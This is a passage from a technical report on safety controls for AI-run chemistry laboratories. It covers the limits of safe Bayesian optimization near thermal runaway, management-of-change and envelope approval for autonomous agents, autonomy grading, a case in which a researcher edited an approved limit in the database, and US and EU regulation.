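4. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might still be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set.
5. It runs the most uncertain of these, adds the result and returns to step 2.

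Suppose the limit in the example vessel is 75 °C, the upper bound is 1 °C above each measurement, and doubling the normal feed rate can raise the peak temperature by at most 20 °C. The search for the highest safe feed rate could then go like this:

| Feed rate, relative to normal | Measured peak | Upper bound | Highest rate now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 65 °C | 66 °C | 1.45 |
| 1.45 | 71 °C | 72 °C | 1.60 |
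| 1.60 | 73 °C | 74 °C | 1.65 |

The steps shrink as the temperature nears the limit, much as a barrier function slows the heating within a single experiment, but the method still goes to the boundary of the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapted SafeOpt for small drones, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on that boundary, so exploration moves there.

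Later versions of SafeOpt fit laboratories better. The basic form uses one measured quantity as both the objective and the safety criterion. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives each safety criterion its own model, so a laboratory can maximise yield and limit temperature separately. The safety model is also the sensible place to record a trip. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) first expands the safe region and only then looks for the best point inside it. People could supervise the expansion closely and leave the second stage to run overnight. Anubis, a method cited in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), deals with the related problem of experiments that may turn out to be infeasible for reasons nobody knew in advance.

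*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study in which safe Bayesian optimization reduced constraint violations by about 80 percent when tuning an isotope separation process. A reduction of that size would be valuable because it would place fewer demands on the interlock, but it would not replace the interlock.

*ECCBO* takes a different approach that seems well suited to laboratories. Fast controllers hold the constrained quantities at their targets, and the optimizer only chooses those targets, within fixed ranges. In the simulated reactor, the optimizer reached the limiting concentration without trying any infeasible target. This approach requires a controller that can hold the constrained quantity at its target. A cooling jacket can't hold the temperature of a mixture that produces heat faster than the coolant removes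 it.

### Why runaways and new reagents break the guarantee

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) states that SafeOpt is guaranteed not to violate the constraints as long as its confidence estimates hold. For a dangerous reaction, those estimates can fail in at least four ways.

The most basic is that a runaway has no maximum slope. In the heat balance for the vessel, the temperature is steady when heat production equals heat removal, *Q* = *UA*(*T* − *T*ⱼ). Suppose that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, and ignore for simplicity that the reaction uses up its reagents. If *Q*₀ is the heat the reaction would produce at the jacket temperature, the balance becomes

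*Q*₀ · 2^((*T* − *T*ⱼ)/10) = *UA* · (*T* − *T*ⱼ)

This has a solution only while *Q*₀ is below a critical value of about 5.3 °C × *UA*:

| *Q*₀ as a share of the critical value | Steady temperature above the jacket |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 °C |
| 80% | 6.8 °C |
| 90% | 8.8 °C |
| 99% | 12.5 °C |
| 100% | 14.4 °C |
| 101% | None: the mixture keeps heating |

Between 50 and 90 percent of the critical value, each percentage point raises the temperature by about 0.14 °C. The last point before the critical value raises it by 1.9 °C, and beyond that only the amount of reagent left limits the rise. An optimizer that estimated the slope from measurements at up to 90 percent would classify the next few steps as safe. Using the true slope doesn't fix the method, because the slope grows without limit near the critical value and the safe set could never expand.

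According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, some popular versions drop the maximum slope and rely on the statistical model alone. The bounds then depend on how smooth the model assumes the temperature to be, so the same assumption remains but is harder to see. Making the bounds very wide doesn't solve the problem either, because overly conservative bounds slow the search considerably, according to the stagewise method's paper.

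*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) tested SafeOpt on a simulated reaction in which the optimizer chose the temperature, between 140 and 200 °C, and the acidity. SafeOpt met its safety target only when the measurements were noisy enough, presumably because the noise widened bounds that were otherwise too narrow. The paper's own method met the target at every noise level. However, the target only limits the share of experiments that violate the constraint. Even a small share is much too high if a violation could cause an explosion rather than just spoil a sample.

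The second difficulty is that the method has to measure the quantity it keeps within safe limits. It can learn the peak temperature of normal runs but not the peak after a coolant failure, for the reason given earlier, and no sensor measures the amount of unreacted B.

Third, safe conditions may not be connected. *BOATS* (2024) notes that SafeOpt can have difficulty when the safe region has separate parts and the starting set misses some of them. The example vessel may well be such a case. With 1 mol/L of B, a complete reaction adds 83 °C, so any mixture at 37 °C or below stays within 120 °C even if none of the B has reacted when the coolant fails. At 60 °C, with half of the B reacted, the peak is 102 °C. But at 50 °C, if 90 percent were unreacted, the peak would be 125 °C. A search that started cold would stop near 37 °C and could reach the original recipe only by crossing the dangerous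 range in between.

A new reagent has no known safe setting to build on, and the optimizer may not account for this. The software Óptima uses can represent molecules by numerical descriptors, so that results for one reagent inform predictions for similar ones. This works well for predicting yields but can mislead about safety, since two molecules may have much the same descriptors while one releases twice as much heat. Results from the old reagent would then make the confidence interval for the new one too narrow.

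Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only probabilistic. If each campaign has a 95 percent chance of no violation, a laboratory that runs 100 campaigns a year should expect about five to have at least one violation. A LOPA should treat these violations as initiating events.

Safe Bayesian optimization is therefore a good tool for limits that a laboratory can tolerate crossing occasionally, such as the point at which a gel sets in the tube or a temperature a few degrees below the trip. For a runaway, the laboratory should establish the limits before the campaign begins. It can measure the heat of reaction and the build-up of B in a calorimeter, using amounts too small to hurt anyone, and calculate the limits from those measurements. The optimizer then doesn't have to find that reaction's dangerous limits by experiment. If it proposes a different reagent, the laboratory has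 to repeat the calorimetry.

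## Approving campaigns and controlling changes

If the optimizer running the example vessel proposes a different reagent, somebody has to notice that the old calorimetry no longer applies and pause the campaign until new measurements are made. Chemical plants handle such changes through management of change, a hazard review done before any change takes effect. This works when changes are occasional, but a self-driving laboratory may alter its recipe more than 50 times a day.

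### How chemical plants control change

In the United States, management of change is a legal duty at plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, an unofficial but continuously updated online version of the rule, gives the text of 29 CFR 1910.119 as of August 2026. Before a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorize it. Only a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification, is exempt.

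Replacing the example vessel's thermocouple with the same model is a replacement in kind. Fitting a thicker one is a change, because it would respond more slowly and the 80 °C trip would act later. A technician could easily take this for a routine repair, since the thicker thermocouple might fit the same socket and give the same reading in a steady bath.

The non-mandatory guidance attached to the rule defines change broadly. It includes experimentation, new catalysts, revised computer programs, altered alarms and interlocks, and new operating conditions intended to improve yield, which are what an optimizer searches for. Temporary changes also count. They have caused a number of catastrophes, so plants need to set a time limit on them and check afterwards that everything is back as it was. A change of staff can count too. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't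 Run a Refinery*, an article from a US law firm, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when personnel changes need this kind of review. Handing the night shift to an agent would seem to be a personnel change that needs it.

The depth of the review depends on the change. One authorized person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. A complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. A university laboratory has no such departments, but it can seek approval from the chemist in charge, the person who maintains the robot and a safety officer. At least one reviewer should have no stake in the campaign's result.

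Before restarting, the plant updates its written safe limits and procedures and trains the people whose work is affected. If the change is large enough to alter the safety information, a pre-startup review confirms that these steps are complete. A self-driving laboratory has more to update, including the limits in the checking software, the heat of reaction in any digital twin, the agent's instructions and the notes for whoever is on call. A good final test is to request a value just outside the new limits and confirm that the software rejects it.

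### When every experiment is a change

Applied literally, the guidance would require a review of every experiment that an optimizer proposes. For 20,000 experiments a year, five-minute reviews would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If each review took an hour, the work would require 12 people. Experiments proposed on a Friday night would also wait until Monday, so the lab would lose much of the benefit of a robot that can run through the weekend.

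Five minutes is also too short for a hazard analysis. If one recipe in 1,000 is dangerous, a full-time reviewer will see one about every two weeks, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Most people would stop reading closely long before then, so having a reviewer sign off on every experiment would give the laboratory very little protection.

Approving whole plans reduces the number of decisions a reviewer has to make. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey, a framework that requires a person to approve each plan before any hardware moves. Each plan lists the steps, their dependencies and a safety assessment for the reviewer to examine. But an agent that writes a new plan every hour would still require too many decisions.

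### Approving an envelope for the example vessel

Under the guidance to the US rule, operators may adjust a process freely within its established limits and need a review only to operate outside them. The guidance also lets plants that make custom batches use one hazard analysis of a representative batch to cover the others, if the ingredient ratios change only slightly and the chemistry is documented for the full range.

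An operating envelope, analysed once as the HAZOP section described, applies the same idea to a campaign. An optimizer may not keep to slight changes, so the documentation of the full range matters more than it would in a plant. An approval for the example vessel could look like this:

| | Approved | Needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents | A and B in one solvent | Any other reagent, solvent or grade |
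| Energy | Predicted peak of at most 110 °C if the coolant fails | A higher predicted peak, or a measured heat of reaction above the value used |
| Scale | Half a litre | A larger vessel, or batches stored together |
| Equipment | Listed pump, stirrer, jacket and sensors | Anything but a replacement in kind |
| Software | Named versions of the model, its instructions and the checking software | A new version of any of them |
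| Amount of work | 5,000 experiments in three months | More experiments, or a later end date |
| Events | Normal running | A high-temperature trip, or several refused requests |

The original recipe has a predicted peak of 102 °C, so it is inside the envelope. At 60 °C, with half of B unreacted, the agent may raise the concentration to as much as 1.2 mol/L without asking for approval. The software rejects 1.5 mol/L, and the agent can then request a review.

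Scale needs its own line in the approval because a reaction that is safe in one vessel can run away in a larger one. Suppose a reaction heats the mixture by 2 °C per minute, and the cooling jacket on a half-litre vessel can cool it by 3 °C per minute. A five-litre vessel of the same shape has less than half as much wall area per litre, so its jacket can cool the mixture by only about 1.4 °C per minute. The temperature then rises, even though the recipe's settings are the same.

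In the LOPA, the expected number of accidents is proportional to the number of experiments, so limiting one limits the other. The limit also makes the approval expire. The US rule requires plants to revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years, by which time this laboratory would have run 100,000 experiments.

Software is the hardest item to judge. A new version of a language model is hard to call a replacement in kind, because nobody has a design specification for its behaviour, and models with similar scores in chat differed enormously when they controlled Alt's simulated robot. But the review can be short if no safeguard relies on the model. It then mainly needs to check whether the new version makes dangerous requests more often. If it makes them five times as often, accidents that start with them will also be five times as frequent. A laboratory could estimate the change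 in the rate of requests by replaying old campaigns against a simulated instrument, as Liu and colleagues did to test how well their agent chose samples. It should also specify the model version in its contract or settings, since a supplier might otherwise update the model halfway through a campaign.

When an agent writes new instrument code for every experiment, each experiment brings a program change, and reviewing all that code would make review a bottleneck again. The laboratory can instead review the fixed software that checks each command and treat the generated code as untrusted.

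Repeated small extensions can also add up to an unsafe change. At 60 °C, with half of B unreacted, an extra 0.05 mol/L raises the predicted peak by about 2 °C. A reviewer could reasonably call that minor, but five such approvals would use up the whole 10 °C margin below decomposition. Reviewers should therefore compare each request with the original analysis, not with the last approved value.

### Grading experiments and earning autonomy

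The approval an experiment needs depends on its hazard. The example laboratory could define the hazard levels recommended in *Hazard Identification and Risk Analysis (HIRA) in the LAPP* by predicted peak temperature. At 60 °C and 0.2 mol/L, the mixture cannot exceed 77 °C even if none of B has reacted when the coolant fails, so general rules would be enough. Recipes with peaks from 80 to 110 °C would need an approved envelope, and any hotter recipe would need its own hazard analysis. A recipe with an unmeasured reagent belongs in the highest hazard level until someone measures the reagent, because the predicted peak is a guess.

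*Safe-SDL* grades the system instead of the experiment:

| Level | What the AI system may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advise | Control everything |
| 1 | Assist | Approve each step |
| 2 | Run experiments | Monitor continuously |
| 3 | Run experiments inside a strict envelope | Stand by |
| 4 | Run for extended periods | Check periodically |
| 5 | Act with full independence | Nothing (the paper considers this unachievable at present) |

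A system moves from level 2 to level 3 after completing a series of successful operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. An incident or a violated limit moves it down automatically, and it can advance again only after people have found the cause and verified the correction.

Automatic demotion is a good rule because people under pressure to finish a campaign are poor judges of whether to suspend it. It should depend on logged trips rather than staff reports, because if reporting an incident means the laboratory loses its overnight running, somebody will be tempted to call the incident a sensor fault.

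The promotion rule is much weaker. By the calculation used earlier for fires, 300 operations without an incident show with 95 percent confidence only that the incident rate is below about 1 percent. At 20,000 experiments a year, a 1 percent rate would mean up to about 200 incidents. Hundreds of operations are enough to find out whether a gripper drops vials but not whether a reaction will run away. The record also applies only to the work that produced it, so a year of handling dilute salt solutions does not justify giving a system autonomy with peroxides.

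Laboratories would do better to combine the two kinds of grading. The hazard level should determine which safeguards and measurements are required before anyone approves a campaign, and the system's record should determine how closely people watch it within that level. A good record could justify fewer checks on how the arm handles vials, but it should never justify skipping the calorimetry.

### The Toronto injection limit

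A careful approval can fail within an hour, as it did in the University of Toronto campaign. A researcher approved the agent's limits, including a maximum of 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the researcher wrote the new maximum directly to the campaign record.

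Nothing was harmed. An extra injection takes a few minutes and uses a trace of sample, and the campaign ended after exactly 20 injections, so it never needed the higher limit.

It was still a classic failure of change control. The researcher had the authority to change the limit and a good reason to do so, but there was no proper route for making the change, and the limit in force from then on had never been approved. Like the unchecked pipe at Flixborough, the edit was a modification that kept work going. The agent could not alter its own limits, but a person with access to the database could. The same edit would have worked just as easily if the record had held the example vessel's concentration limit.

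In later simulated campaigns on the same plate, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. When it had 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. This was a single run, but Liu and colleagues conclude that an expert should set the injection budget deliberately, because it affects how the agent searches.

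The campaign limit also did not cover 12 injections that the instrument ran outside the campaign, 11 of them before the campaign was approved. That is harmless on this instrument, but a limit meant to keep a waste bottle from overfilling would have to count every run, whoever started it.

Telling researchers not to edit the record would achieve little, since the next one with a good reason to change a limit would still have no button for requesting an amendment. Amending a limit has to be nearly as quick as editing the record. The software could show the old and new values, ask for a reason and an end date, and send anything that widens the envelope to a second person. It could also keep a protected copy of the approved limits and stop the campaign if the record no longer matches. Narrowing the envelope needs no hazard review, because every remaining condition has already been analysed. However,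 lowering a limit can widen the envelope. Reducing the minimum temperature, for example, allows a colder vessel, in which more B can accumulate.

### What US law requires

The US process safety rule would require much of this, but it almost never applies to a laboratory because its thresholds are too high. For flammable liquids and gases, the threshold is 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. Listed toxic and reactive chemicals have their own thresholds, the lowest of which is 100 pounds, or 45 kilograms, for substances such as phosgene and arsine. The example vessel holds about half a kilogram, and the tank that exploded in Hawaii held less than a kilogram of gas, judging by its volume and pressure.

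The thresholds make sense for a rule aimed at catastrophic releases from plants, but they can't be used to judge what could injure someone at a bench.

Laboratories have a separate rule, 29 CFR 1910.1450. OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* lists its last amendment in 2012, before language models ran experiments. The full text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires the employer to write a Chemical Hygiene Plan, review it at least once a year and appoint a Chemical Hygiene Officer, who must be an employee. The plan must state which operations need prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee. This is the rule's closest equivalent to campaign approval, and a laboratory could write the triggers from the table above into its plan. But the employer chooses which operations need approval, and the rule doesn't mention software changes.

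The rule also has three limits that matter for the example vessel:

- The plan must protect employees from health hazards, such as poisoning and burns from corrosive chemicals. The rule defines explosive and self-reactive chemicals separately, as physical hazards. Training has to cover these, but the plan itself need not analyse a runaway.
- It covers only work that is not part of a production process and does not simulate one. A campaign to raise the yield of something a company plans to manufacture may fall outside it. According to OSHA's *Hospitals eTool*, so does making a chemical for sale, even in small quantities.
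- It protects employees, so a student whom the university does not employ may not be covered.

The rule exempts uses that cannot expose anyone. A laboratory might claim this exemption for a sealed robot cell, but the rule's examples are test strips and pregnancy test kits, and people still restock and repair the cell.

US employers also have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards, whatever the quantity of material. That duty doesn't specify when a laboratory must repeat a hazard analysis, so an agent in a US laboratory can often change a recipe without any specific federal rule requiring a new analysis.

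### What EU law requires

The EU's new machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), apply from January 2027. They exclude machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exclusion fits a rig built for one doctoral project, but not a robot arm sold to both factories and laboratories. Use in a permanent facility that runs campaigns for years would be hard to describe as temporary, though the regulation's definitions don't settle the point.

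Where the exclusion does not apply, anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer. A university that joins an arm, a pump and a stirrer into one automated system could therefore have a manufacturer's duties without selling anything.

The regulation also covers changes, but more narrowly than management of change does. It applies to a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. The manufacturer must not have foreseen the modification, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain new protective measures, such as a guard that can't be added without altering the safety controls. A software update that let the arm swing outside its fence could qualify. A more concentrated recipe probably would not, because it doesn't change the machine.

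The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the products that need assessment by an independent body. For AI, the important ones are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. A camera that stops the dosing pump and keeps learning from new images would be an example. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the category includes networks that are trained once and then frozen, as many in laboratories are.

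An agent that only chooses recipes performs no safety function, so it falls outside this category. An independent body would have to assess the machine-learning camera that stops the pump, but wouldn't have to assess the agent, even though the agent starts the pump. Exempting the agent is defensible if the safeguards are independent of it, but otherwise leaves a serious gap.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will not fill that gap soon. Under a 2026 amendment, the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Functional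 safety standards so far offer little help with language models, since even the draft of the next IEC 61508-1 would probably grade only the hardware that runs them.

### Who is responsible when no person chose the experiment

The duties in these rules don't depend on who chose an experiment. The US rules place them on the employer, and the Machinery Regulation places them mainly on the manufacturer, which may be the same laboratory. An agent is neither an employer nor a manufacturer. If it doses too much B and somebody is hurt, the employer cannot claim that nobody made the decision, because the employer decided to let the agent choose and set the limits on its choices.

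The division of responsibility beyond that is much less clear. For example, a customer's agent might send a dangerous recipe to a cloud laboratory with staff in the building. US rules place the duties to those staff on the laboratory that employs them, even though the customer set the objective and another company trained the model. None of the rules described here covers how the three should share the blame, so contracts and courts will probably decide.

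To avoid confusion among its staff, a laboratory should name in each campaign record the person who approved the envelope, the person who may stop the campaign and the person on call. Investigators can then start with the hazard analysis if an accident happens inside the envelope, or with the software or person that let the request through if it happens outside.
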